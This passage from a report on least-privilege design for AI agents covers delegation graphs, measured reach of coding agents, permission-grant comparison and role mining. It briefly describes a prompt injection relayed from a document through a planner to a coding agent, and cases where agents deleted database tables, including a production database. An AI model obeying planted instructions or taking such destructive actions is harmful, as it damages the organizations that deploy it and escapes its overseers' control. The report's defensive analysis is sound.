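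A company's existing permission system can supply part of the graph. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) add agents to a graph of which people may view or edit which resources. An agent can open a document only if a chain of delegations leads from a person who may open that document to the agent. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organization to which the document belongs. Ibrahim and Li proved that adding agents this way leaves people's access unchanged and that every access by an agent meets both conditions.

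In their example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which uses one agent to read documents and another to change code. A malicious instruction in a document can't give the reading agent access to the code, but that agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planner may then ask the coding agent to carry it out. Every agent would be acting within its delegation. The delegation graph would need "acts on output from" connections to show this route.

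Ibrahim and Li tested the speed of their system on synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest model, with about 786,000 recorded relations, the median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds, and the average check took 2.2 times as long as without agents. That is fast enough for practical use, but the tests didn't measure how much unneeded access the agents had.

### Reach measured in coding agents

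The most direct measurements come from Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. They used source code and controlled experiments to determine which were possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each outcome, they worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring it about, counting the agent, its user and any reviewing model.

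| Configuration | Outcomes possible (of 599) | Outcomes that also require the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 7 |

OpenCode's plan mode restricts the agent's ordinary file editor, but this doesn't change what the agent can bring about, because it can still edit files through its command shell. Gemini's plan mode removes the shell, which eliminates 86% of the possible outcomes. The shell, like the invoice agent's build jobs, is a single operation that accounts for most of the agent's reach.

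Switching Codex to full access adds only two outcomes, but the agent no longer needs anyone's approval for 279 others. A single reach figure wouldn't show this change, so a company should also record which operations the agent can complete alone. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add a check. For example, OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself.

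Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals as inputs to their experiments, so the results show where a person has to agree but not whether a real person would spot a dangerous request. They note that people accept most permission prompts. Their reach figures are lower bounds, since they may have missed a route. The 599 outcomes are a general list not tied to a particular task, so the study measures reach but not excess reach.

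### Recording the gap between mandate and authority

Excess reach is awkward for security teams to track because it often involves no faulty product. A product flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue, and a fix from the vendor. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that an agent can be dangerous even when every component works as documented. They propose a lasting record of the gap between the agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what instructions, tickets, policies and approved exceptions authorize the agent to do. Effective authority is what the agent can cause with its combined tools, credentials and connections, except what the company's controls reliably block.

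The evidence of an agent's mandate may support a given effect, contradict it or leave it unknown. A person reviews unknown effects, which do not automatically count as violations. This three-way classification is more realistic than dividing the invoice agent's 43 operations into needed and unneeded, because the organization may never have decided whether the agent should be able to close its own tickets.

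A gap qualifies for a record if it outlasts a single session, applies to a kind of task that the company expects, and lets the agent cause something consequential. The effect must also exceed the mandate, lack a required check beforehand, or leave too little evidence for anyone to trace it. The record has eight fields, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Content for the invoice agent |
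|---|---|
| Identity and class | Invoice agent can run build jobs; account too broad |
| Exposure window and scope | From the day the account was copied; one agent, one build server |
| Mandate basis | Task description covers matching invoices, drafting payments and reporting mismatches |
| Effective authority and gap | 25 operations through the build credential, with no approval step |
| Evidence | Account settings and a harmless test job |
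| Owner and disposition | Head of IT; fix before launch |
| Remediation | Remove the right to start build jobs |
| Closure evidence | A new test job fails, and a fresh search finds no other route to the credential |

The proposal rests on one anonymized case. Three developers had turned off approval prompts for their coding agents, and their environments contained credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had created them and intended to rebuild them, so the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But nothing in the setup distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. Someone reviewing alerts would have closed both deletions as harmless, whereas a record of this gap would stay open until the agents' access changed.

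Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such records lead to faster or more lasting fixes. The records do provide a place to put the result of a reach calculation, and their closure field requires a new test as well as an edited permission list.

### What a graph leaves out

A graph contains only the credentials that someone has found. Salomon and colleagues concede that effective authority is hard to enumerate when agents discover credentials, pass work to other agents or change their environment as they go. A missing credential makes the computed reach too small, while the assumption that every program will do whatever it can makes it too large, so the result is neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum. The company also has to recompute it as permissions change.

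People who act on an agent's output are harder to include in the graph than programs. An engineer can read the payments program's code and list the six things a ticket can make it do, but nobody can make such a list for the manager who approves drafts or a supplier who receives a message from the company's address. A workable compromise is to include what people routinely do with the agent's output, such as approving a draft that the agent has marked as matching. Assuming that people will do anything an agent asks would let almost every agent reach the whole company, while omitting people would ignore the agent's ability to persuade them. People can also alter the graph while the agent is running. According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), anyone with the right to answer a coding agent's permission prompt also has the right to change its permission policy.

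A graph of separate operations can also miss what they do in sequence. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that an agent with permission to read confidential documents and to send outside mail can leak the documents without violating either permission. A hypergraph can represent this combination, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand. Even then, neither Spera's search nor Parisel's accounts for timing. The graph is the same whether the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details after approval or before the manager reviews the draft, when the manager might notice the change.

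## When is one set of permissions smaller than another?

To give an agent as little authority as its task allows, an organization has to be able to tell which of two grants is smaller. The right to read purchase orders is clearly smaller than the right to read and edit them. But suppose the manufacturer can give its invoice agent either the right to read and edit purchase orders or the right to read every record in the finance department. Either would let the agent look up an order, but the first would also let it alter orders and the second would also let it see salaries. Ranking the grants by the number of operations each allows would treat an altered order and an exposed salary as equally bad.

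### Comparing grants by what they contain

The safest comparison is inclusion. One grant is smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does and something more. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, turns this idea into a formal ordering. Let T be the set of operations that a task requires, and let A(F) be the footprint of a grant F. Imagine a vendor that offers four scopes:

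| Scope | Footprint |
|---|---|
| `mail` | Read mail |
| `orders` | Read orders, edit orders |
| `finance.readonly` | Read orders, read salaries |
| `finance` | Read orders, edit orders, read salaries, edit salaries |

If the task is to read orders, the definitions work out as follows:

- A grant is **sufficient** if T ⊆ A(F), so that its footprint covers the whole task. Every scope except `mail` is sufficient.
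- F is **no larger than** G if A(F) ⊆ A(G). By this test `orders` is smaller than `finance`, but neither `orders` nor `finance.readonly` is smaller than the other.
- A sufficient grant is **minimal** if no other sufficient grant is smaller. Both `orders` and `finance.readonly` are minimal, and `finance` is not.
- An **antichain** is a set of grants in which no footprint contains another. The two minimal grants form one.

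When a task has one minimal grant, that grant is the least privilege for the task. When it has several, the principle of least privilege gives no way to choose among them.

Checking inclusion requires no judgment about how dangerous an operation is, so a computer can do it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a check for whether an updated policy is more permissive than a reference policy. A company could use it to approve any change that only removes access. The check is less helpful when a company swaps one minimal grant for another, such as `orders` for `finance.readonly`, because the swap adds access in either direction.

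A task can have several minimal grants because there is more than one way to do it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, note that one plan may need a local secret where another needs a remote service. This is an old difficulty in software. According to *Apples and Oranges* (2015), the most intuitive way to build a feature may need far more privileges than the alternatives. Xu studied a different cause. Vendors sell operations in overlapping bundles, so a task can have several minimal grants even when its exact operations are fixed.

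### How often there is no single smallest grant

Google and Microsoft both publish tables of which permissions authorize which operations. Xu analyzed 23,852 methods (callable operations) across 517 Google services. Of the methods that need a scope, Google's term for a permission, 46% list more than one, and any one of them is enough to call the method. The Microsoft data covers Graph, the interface to the company's mail, files, user directory and device management. It contains 22,305 links between 919 permissions and the endpoints (web addresses) they open.

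Xu built tasks from the structure of these tables. A Google task consists of all the methods for one resource type, and a Graph task consists of endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then found every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

| Catalogue | Tasks | Tasks with no unique minimum | Distinct antichains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user at work | 493 | 29.8% | 51 |
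| Graph, under the app's own identity | 450 | 30.7% | 45 |
| Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% | 3 |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% | 24 |

Google's rate is about a tenth of Microsoft's, which Xu attributes to Google's narrower scopes for each service. The 33.3% figure comes from only eight tasks. Many tasks also share the same antichain, so the whole result depends on about 120 conflicts in the design of two catalogues.

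The tasks come from the vendors' tables, not from records of agents' work, so the 29.8% is a share of the tasks someone could construct from Graph. An agent that mostly performs a few common tasks could encounter the problem much more or much less often. The tables also omit a limit on delegated access. Microsoft explains that when an app acts for a user, its privileges depend on the user's own permissions as well as the app's. Two grants that are incomparable in the tables could therefore be identical in effect for an employee who can't perform any of the operations on which they differ.

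Minimal grants can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. For Graph apps acting for a user at work, the widest grant in an antichain typically allows 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest. At Google, it typically allows twice as many. In the extreme cases, an app can edit a Teams channel message with a grant of 6 operations or one of 265, and an app can manage projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, with a grant of 248 operations or one of 12,247, more than half of all the methods in the Google data.

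A vendor can always remove such a conflict by adding a permission that covers only the overlap between the two footprints. The task lies in that overlap, so the new permission would be sufficient and smaller than both. In the invented example, it would be a scope for reading orders only. Between 41% and 67% of incomparable pairs involve neither different services nor a trade-off between breadth and changes. Typically, one permission in these pairs is coarse but covers a narrow area, while the other is fine but covers a wide area. Xu suggests an intermediate scope for these.

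Microsoft has been adding narrower permissions. One of them, AppRegistration.Create, only lets an app create new app registrations, and Microsoft intends it to reduce overuse of the broader Application.ReadWrite.All, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). But a new permission can also create a choice between grants that can't be ranked by size. Xu found that an app can manage registrations with either Application.ReadWrite.All or the combination of AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All, and neither grant contains the other. The second option was impossible before Microsoft added AppRegistration.Create.

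Even when there is a single smallest set of permissions that works, it can still allow too much. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace and concluded that Google's scopes divide data too coarsely, so apps have to fetch more than they need and filter it afterwards.

### A narrow grant that can write or a wide one that mostly reads

In Xu's clearest example, either of two minimal grants lets an agent read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analyzing large datasets. The figures for managing app registrations show the same conflict.

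| Task | Grant | Operations | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read BigQuery project details | `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| Read BigQuery project details | `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |
| Manage app registrations | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| Manage app registrations | AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

The `bigquery` scope covers 10 services and the read-only scope covers 27. An agent with the `bigquery` scope could damage the company's datasets, while an agent with the read-only scope could read from almost three times as many services. Oddly, the read-only scope has 61 operations that Xu classified as changes. Xu classified operations mainly by their HTTP verb, the part of a web request that normally indicates whether it fetches or changes data. For some reads that need a long query, Google uses a verb that normally indicates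 a change. Xu tried to exclude these reads by name, but some of the 61 may be reads that the rule missed.

Xu scored each grant on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant includes any administrative operations. In the BigQuery case, `bigquery` has fewer operations and services but more operations that change something. At least two of the measures disagreed in this way on 28.7% of incomparable pairs at Google. On Graph, the figure was 23.4% for apps acting for a user at work and 15.7% for apps with their own identity. Other ways of counting changes and administrative access gave figures between 14.3% and 30.8%, so the disagreement doesn't depend on one debatable rule.

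The measures don't conflict on the remaining pairs, so a company can often choose sensibly between two grants even when neither contains the other. For example, it would have little reason to choose the 265-operation grant for editing a Teams message over the 6-operation one unless the smaller grant included something unusually dangerous.

### What privilege levels hide

Many systems avoid the problem by assigning each permission a level. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents choose excessive tools, uses five levels that run from observation to bulk or administrative control. Each of its tasks was designed to have a single least-privileged skill, but real catalogues may not have one for every task.

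Any two grants can be compared by level, but the result is often a tie. When Xu gave each grant the level of its most powerful permission, Microsoft's scale tied 67.4% of incomparable pairs for apps acting for a user at work and 74.4% for apps with their own identity. The scale also tied 61% of pairs in which one grant strictly contained the other, so the problem is mainly that four levels are too few. Using only the highest level adds to the problem, because a grant with one administrative permission stays at the same level if someone adds 50 more permissions to read data.

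Google publishes no comparable scale for its whole catalogue. According to Google's *OAuth App Verification*, the company sorts scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and reviews apps that request either of the last two. Xu instead rebuilt the five-level scale from the names and verbs of Google's methods, in three versions that tied 90.7% to 98.7% of incomparable pairs. The verbs-only version tied 92.0% at Google and 89.0% to 92.0% on Graph, so the choice of scale explains much of the difference between the vendors.

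Xu's most striking tie is between two minimal grants for the same task, listing and creating the records that let apps act on users' behalf. Directory.ReadWrite.All gives access to 355 endpoints and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All to 11, yet Microsoft rates both at level 4.

The tie at Level 4 is more reasonable than the endpoint counts suggest. Microsoft describes the larger permission as "broadly equivalent to a global tenant admin", meaning someone who controls the organization's entire Microsoft account. The smaller one covers only 11 endpoints, but it lets an app manage delegated permissions for any service, so an agent with it could grant access to mail or files. Level 4 is a fair warning about both, but an administrator can't see from the rating that the larger permission also opens hundreds of endpoints the task doesn't need.

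Levels also depend on who assigns them. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled 3,264 tools as read, write or administer and gave each a cost from 1 to 10. An independent rater labelled 150 of the tools and chose the same class for 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the researchers chose write and the rater chose administer, which is probably the distinction an approver cares about most. The costs differed by 1.14 points on average.

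### Which grants six models chose

Xu also tested whether language models pick the smaller grant. Xu gave six frontier models from six vendors a task and a list of sufficient grants, and asked each model to choose one. In the first two conditions, every grant on the list was minimal. In the third, Xu mixed minimal grants with strictly larger ones and told the models to choose the one that gave the least additional authority.

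| Condition | Decisions | Fewest operations | Smallest on all four measures | Worse than another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grants, names only | 588 | 54.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Minimal grants, with operation counts | 588 | 79.9% | 52.9% | 12.9% |
| Minimal and larger grants | 1,708 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 22.1% |

The last column counts choices where another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one. No preference between narrow access and harmless access could justify such a choice.

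In the mixed condition, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, so an evaluation that checked only for minimality would give them a nearly perfect score. Yet more than a fifth of their choices were worse than another option on the same list, and about 18% allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option.

Showing the operation counts helped some models more than others. Three then took the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time, and the other three between 53.1% and 76.5%. Xu also repeated some decisions five times with more randomness in the models' output, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 73.7% of cases.

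A deployed agent usually has to write its own request instead of picking from a list of grants that all work, so it could ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. Xu deliberately excluded these errors, so the results cover only how models compare grants and don't show how often agents ask for too much.

Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of two to eight Google methods to test whether agents that request permissions one step at a time end up with more than they need. A program that took the narrowest minimal grant at each step finished with the smallest grant for the whole sequence at least 98.8% of the time. Even a program that took the widest minimal grant at each step exceeded the smallest on only 5.5% of sequences. Graph's table lacks the information needed for the same test, and its overlapping permissions might give a worse result.

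### Choosing a measure for a decision

If one footprint lies inside another, it can't have more operations, more high-risk operations or a higher weighted total. These simpler measures matter when neither footprint contains the other, and each suits a different decision.

A permission count is good for tracking one system as administrators clean up its permissions. A company could repeat Yeboah-Duako and Datta's comparison of granted and needed permissions after each round of changes to see whether the gap narrows. The count is a poor way to choose between different grants because it doesn't measure what an agent could change, and it would rank `bigquery` ahead of the read-only scope.

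Counting only high-risk permissions is better for deciding which requests need a person's approval. AWS also has a check of this kind, and in one of its examples a policy fails because it includes the rights to stop and delete an audit log. The result depends entirely on the list of critical permissions, and the right list depends on what the company fears. Parisel (2025), in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces*, needed two separate measures for Microsoft's cloud. For system settings, an account's score is in effect a three-digit number, with the hundreds digit for its most powerful right to change settings, the tens digit for actions and the units digit for reading. The right to change one minor component therefore scores 100, compared with 9 for reading settings across the whole organization. For customer data, where a leak can be as damaging as a forgery, Parisel treats reading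 and writing as equally serious.

Weighted operations help a company decide what to fix first. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, weight the calls an agent doesn't need by whether someone can undo them and whom they affect:

| Kind of call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible, affects a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
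| Irreversible, affects a third party or money | 27 |

These weights would change the manufacturer's priorities. By a plain count, the invoice agent's access to build jobs is a bigger problem than its influence on the payments program, because it leads to 25 operations rather than six. Suppose that 10 of the 25 are irreversible, the other 15 are harmless to undo, and all 25 affect only the company. The build jobs then score 10 × 9 + 15 × 1 = 105. The six payment operations score 6 × 27 = 162, so the company should deal with them first.

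But the order of the four kinds doesn't determine the ranking. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the build jobs score 45 and the payments 24, which reverses the ranking. A company that uses a weighted score should therefore test whether its ranking changes under other plausible weights, and look at the individual operations if it does.

Xu recommends showing the minimal alternatives to whoever approves a grant, who can then consider the agent's other permissions. For an agent that reads mail from strangers and can send mail, the wide read-only scope may be the worse choice, because an attacker who misled the agent could leak data from 27 services. If the agent has no way to send anything out, the company may prefer the read-only scope to one with 144 ways to change the company's data.

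## What can role engineering say about the permissions an agent needs?

Comparing grants by size only helps once a company knows which operations the task requires. Role engineering, the work of deciding which roles an organization needs and which permissions belong in each, has dealt with this problem for human employees since the 1990s. Some methods start from people's duties, and others from a company's existing permissions or usage records. The second approach takes less work but tends to carry old mistakes into the new roles. A new agent also has no usage records to start from.

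### Starting from duties

Coyne (1996), in *Role Engineering*, treats defining roles as a matter of finding out what the work requires. In outline, the method is:

1. Collect what people do as pairs of a verb and an object, such as "authorize payment".
2. Group the activities that a single person should perform.
3. Name and describe each group, which is now a candidate role, and remove duplicates.
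4. Identify the smallest set of permissions that each role needs.
5. Simulate the work with only those permissions.

Coyne then adds constraints, such as a rule that nobody may hold two particular roles at once, and hierarchies of related roles.

For the manufacturer's invoice agent, the first step might produce "read invoice", "find purchase order", "draft payment" and "report mismatch". These suggest four operations: reading mail, reading purchase orders, creating payment drafts and opening tickets. The simulation would soon show that the agent needs three more. It must open attachments because most invoices arrive that way, read delivery notes to make sense of partial deliveries, and read supplier records because only these distinguish two suppliers with similar names. That makes seven operations. No step involves changing bank details or starting build jobs, so the role excludes those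 rights.

Epstein and Sandhu considered it too complex to go directly from a role to its permissions. They put jobs, work patterns and tasks in between, so that an analyst can break a role down in smaller steps. Other methods start from scenarios, which describe a piece of work from beginning to end and are less likely to miss an intermediate step.

All of this takes time from people who know the work well. Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues note that role engineering is one of the most expensive parts of adopting role-based access control, which is why researchers looked for ways to automate it.

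### Starting from existing permissions

Role mining derives roles by algorithm from the permissions people already hold. Its input is a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each permission, where 1 means that the user holds the permission. Suppose the manufacturer has four employees who work with orders and invoices:

| Employee | Read orders | Draft payments | Edit supplier records | Edit orders | Start build jobs |
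|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm splits this matrix into two smaller ones. The first shows which employee has which role:

| Employee | Clerk | Buyer | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second shows which role includes which permission:

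| Role | Read orders | Draft payments | Edit supplier records | Edit orders | Start build jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Builder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the two matrices gives back the original, as long as 1 + 1 counts as 1. This rule means an employee holds a permission if at least one of her roles includes it. Dina gets the right to read orders from both of her roles, but her entry for that permission is still 1. The algorithm finds only the groupings, so a person has to supply role names like "clerk".

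Two roles would not be enough. Whichever role lets Ben start build jobs can't go to anyone else. Carla needs a role that lets her edit orders, and it can't include drafting payments, because she doesn't have that right. Ana therefore needs a third role to draft payments.

Jaideep Vaidya, Vijayalakshmi Atluri and Qi Guo defined the role mining problem in 2007 as finding the smallest set of roles that reproduces the matrix exactly. They showed that deciding whether k roles are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Their proof uses the set basis problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The task in that problem is to decide whether k building-block sets are enough to form every set in a given collection by union. If each set in the collection is one user's permissions, the building blocks are the roles, so a fast method for role mining would also solve the set basis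 problem quickly.

Checking every possible role becomes impractical as the number of permissions grows. Five permissions can form 31 roles, while 40 can form more than a trillion. Practical tools therefore use shortcuts that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one.

### Why mining repeats old mistakes

For security, the goal of role mining is a bigger problem than the hardness result. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) describes preserving the authorizations in the input matrix as a basic soundness requirement, so a correct result keeps any excess permissions the matrix contains.

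Suppose Ben used to work in IT, and nobody removed his right to start build jobs when he moved to accounts. Exact mining would create a separate role for that right, which a reviewer might notice because it has only one permission and one member. If Ana and Dina also had the unneeded right, the result would be simpler, with two roles reproducing the matrix exactly. But the clerk role would then include the right to start build jobs, and every new clerk would inherit it.

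One reply is to let the mined roles differ slightly from the matrix. Vaidya, Atluri and Guo defined two versions of this problem. The first is to find the fewest roles that get at most δ cells wrong, and the second is to fix the number of roles and minimize the number of wrong cells. With δ = 1, the manufacturer needs only the clerk and buyer roles, which reproduce 19 of the 20 cells and remove Ben's leftover right. But the matrix would look the same if Ben had to run a build once a month for the accounting software, and the algorithm would still remove the right because it is rare.

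Probabilistic mining has a similar weakness. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) describes work by Ian Molloy, Youngja Park and Suresh Chari that applied latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method best known for finding topics in documents. Their approach treats each user as a document and each permission as a word, so a role resembles a topic, in which some permissions are much more likely than others. An analyst can then drop the unlikely ones, but this would not remove a permission that all the clerks hold by mistake, because it would look highly likely.

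Hybrid methods add information about the business, such as each employee's department and job title. *Mining roles with semantic meanings* looks for roles that correspond to something recognizable in the organization. Ben's department would explain his right to draft payments but not his right to start build jobs, which suggests that the second right may be a mistake. But if everyone in accounts had been given the right to start build jobs by mistake, it would match the department and this check would miss it.

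A company can also improve the roles it has instead of mining new ones. *Optimization of Access Control Policies*, by Kern, Baumer and colleagues, defines optimization as raising the quality of existing policies, and collects 16 properties that researchers use to judge quality. Some of these conflict. For example, adding rules can make a policy more complete but also harder to understand. The paper distinguishes optimization from repeatedly generating every policy from scratch, which assumes that an algorithm can produce good policies without human help. Small changes are easier for a reviewer to check, but the reviewer still needs evidence of what the work requires, which neither the matrix nor the organization chart contains.

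### Learning from what people use

Usage logs do contain some of that evidence. If no clerk has started a build job for months, an algorithm that works from logs will leave that permission out of the clerk role, even if every clerk holds it. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) presented what they believed was the first algorithm to derive attribute-based policies from logs. Such policies grant access based on properties of the user, the operation, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let accounts staff edit orders only from the company's network.

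A policy mined from logs can grant too little, which stops people from working, or too much. Molloy, Park and Chari combined the two errors into one score by adding the number of missing permissions to λ times the number of excess ones, so a lower score is better. Suppose a strict policy has two missing permissions and 10 excess ones, while a loose policy has none missing and 40 excess. With λ = 0.1, the strict policy scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the loose one scores 4. With λ = 0.01, the strict policy scores 2.1 and the loose one scores 0.4. Choosing λ means deciding how many excess permissions the company will accept to avoid one missing permission, which is 10 when λ = 0.1 and 100 when λ = 0.01.

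Sanders and Yue tested this trade-off on 4.7 million log events from a software company. Its 38 users had worked in Amazon's cloud for 16 months under a policy that allowed everything, so the log showed what people did when nothing stopped them. The researchers mined a policy from one period, usually 30 days, and compared it with what users did immediately afterwards. They used two measures:

- The true positive rate is the share of later actions that the policy would have allowed. A low rate means the policy grants too little.
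- The false positive rate is the share of unused privileges that the policy would have granted. A high rate means it grants too much.

Over a wide range of settings, the policies would have allowed more than 98% of later actions. Their false positive rate ranged from 5% to more than 99%, depending on the weight the researchers gave to excess privileges. Anyone who reuses the method should test this weight first. The printed formula would make policies stricter as the weight rises, but in the reported results they become looser.

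Both measures may make a policy look better than it is in practice. Sanders and Yue counted each valid combination of user, operation and circumstances as a separate privilege, which gave 510 million in the main experiments. At a false positive rate of 5%, a policy would still grant about 25 million unused combinations, although many of them differ only in details such as the user's location. The true positive rate counts every event equally, so it mostly reflects common actions. Active users averaged about 9,700 actions in the last month. Blocking one action, such as an urgent database restore, would lower an average active user's rate by about 0.01 percentage points.

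The length of the observation period matters because people do different things in different months. Active users performed an average of 63 different actions in the last month, compared with 168 over the full 16 months. A longer period captures more of what people need, but also more work they have since stopped doing. Sanders and Yue gave periods from 7 to 60 days an overall score, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.9963 at 7 days to 0.9993 at 30, then fell to 0.9987 at 60. These differences are small, so the result is better evidence against very short periods than for any particular length.

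Using attributes helped more than using longer logs. Attribute-based policies built from 30 days of logs allowed more of what users needed than role-based policies built from 120 days. They could also be stricter than role-based policies built from only three days. The role-based policies came from a simple method in Sanders and Yue's earlier *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, which grants whatever permissions people used during the observation period.

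Running such an algorithm also takes work. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) points out that an analyst has to write custom scripts and repeat the process whenever new logs arrive. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) found language models too erratic to mine policies unaided, and suggests having them simplify policies that a conventional algorithm has mined.

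### What cloud tools generate

AWS has a standard feature that generates policies from logs. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, it reads up to 90 days of an account's activity logs and drafts a policy from the actions it finds. The draft lists individual actions for some services but names only the service for others, and an administrator has to fill in the missing actions. The administrator also has to replace placeholders with specific resource names.

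The draft has gaps that matter for agents. The tool doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as reading a particular stored file, which may be most of what an agent does. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to a cloud service, because the logs don't record it. That right can greatly extend an agent's reach, since the service can then act with the role's permissions. The tool's analysis includes denied actions, so a reviewer should check that the draft doesn't grant something the agent tried to do and was refused.

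Another approach is to tighten an existing policy instead of drafting a new one. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for the strictest policy that still allows every logged request and keeps the original's structure. In the paper's example, a teacher lets assistants perform any action that starts with `s3:Get` on any course file. In the log, they only download files from the autumn folder, so the tool narrows the rule to downloads from that folder. The new rule covers the whole folder, not just the logged files, so the assistants can still open the next student's homework.

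Colleagues of the researchers at AWS volunteered 11 roles with three months of logs. The tool removed an average of 76% of the allowed actions. To check whether the new policies were too strict, the researchers built them from only the first part of each log and tested them on the whole log. Policies built from the first half allowed every request, but one role's policy built from the first 10% allowed only 62%. Some logs began with requests to create resources or write data, while later requests dealt with other resources, so the early requests didn't predict the later ones well.

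These tools need the program to run with broad permissions first. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the program's source code. It works out permissions from the program's calls to AWS services, much as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did, and adds permissions those calls require indirectly. For example, storing a file in an encrypted folder also requires permission to generate an encryption key, even though the program's code never explicitly requests one.

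Filieri and colleagues tested the tool on ten small applications, each written in four languages. Its policies were sufficient for nine of them. The tenth failed because of a missing entry, which the researchers later fixed. On average, the policies allowed between 2.2 and 4.4 times as many actions as the applications needed, depending on the language. Even the best combination of Amazon's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many.

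On a larger chatbot application, the tool's policies worked for 11 of 12 components. The twelfth made a call through a helper library that the tool didn't recognize. According to the abstract, the tool's policies have about 60% fewer permissions than the developers' own, but they allow 586 actions in total and the developers' allow 937, a reduction of 37%. Most of the difference comes from one component, for which the tool allowed 70 actions and the developers allowed 339. Across the other 11, the developers' policies allow only 16% more actions, and for two of these components the tool allowed more than the developers did.

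### From employees' roles to agents' permissions

Source code is a weaker guide to the permissions an agent needs than to those an ordinary program needs. A tool like IAM Policy Autopilot can show which operations an agent's tools can call, but the model selects which tools to use and what to use them on. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, the post that announced the tool, AWS warns that the tool can't predict which storage folder a program will open if the program chooses one while running. Agents routinely make such choices. The tool may be more useful where an agent writes down its plan before acting. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), the tool can now derive permissions from a Terraform plan, a file listing intended changes to cloud infrastructure. If an agent wrote such a plan, a company could review it and grant only the permissions it requires.

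AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends starting an agent with no permissions, adding what each task requires, and using logs to generate a baseline. It also recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes and quarterly reviews. If an agent gets an access error, the company should find out whether the agent had a legitimate reason for the request before granting more permissions. This is sensible, but an agent that has never run has no logs to generate a baseline from.

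Test runs can provide a first log. The teacher in D'Antoni and colleagues' paper does this with a practice session before the course begins. A small number of tests may miss a rare need. If one invoice in 100 requires a certain permission, a random sample of n invoices will include at least one such invoice with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 invoices and 95% for 300. It is better to choose unusual cases deliberately, such as a credit note or an order in a foreign currency, as in Coyne's simulation of the work.

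A test log records what an agent did, which may be more than it needed to. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests. With an agent, the company also has to rule out actions caused by mistakes or by instructions that outsiders planted. A policy mined from the PocketOS agent's activity would have included permission to delete the production database. Someone therefore has to compare the log with the task before using the log to grant permissions.

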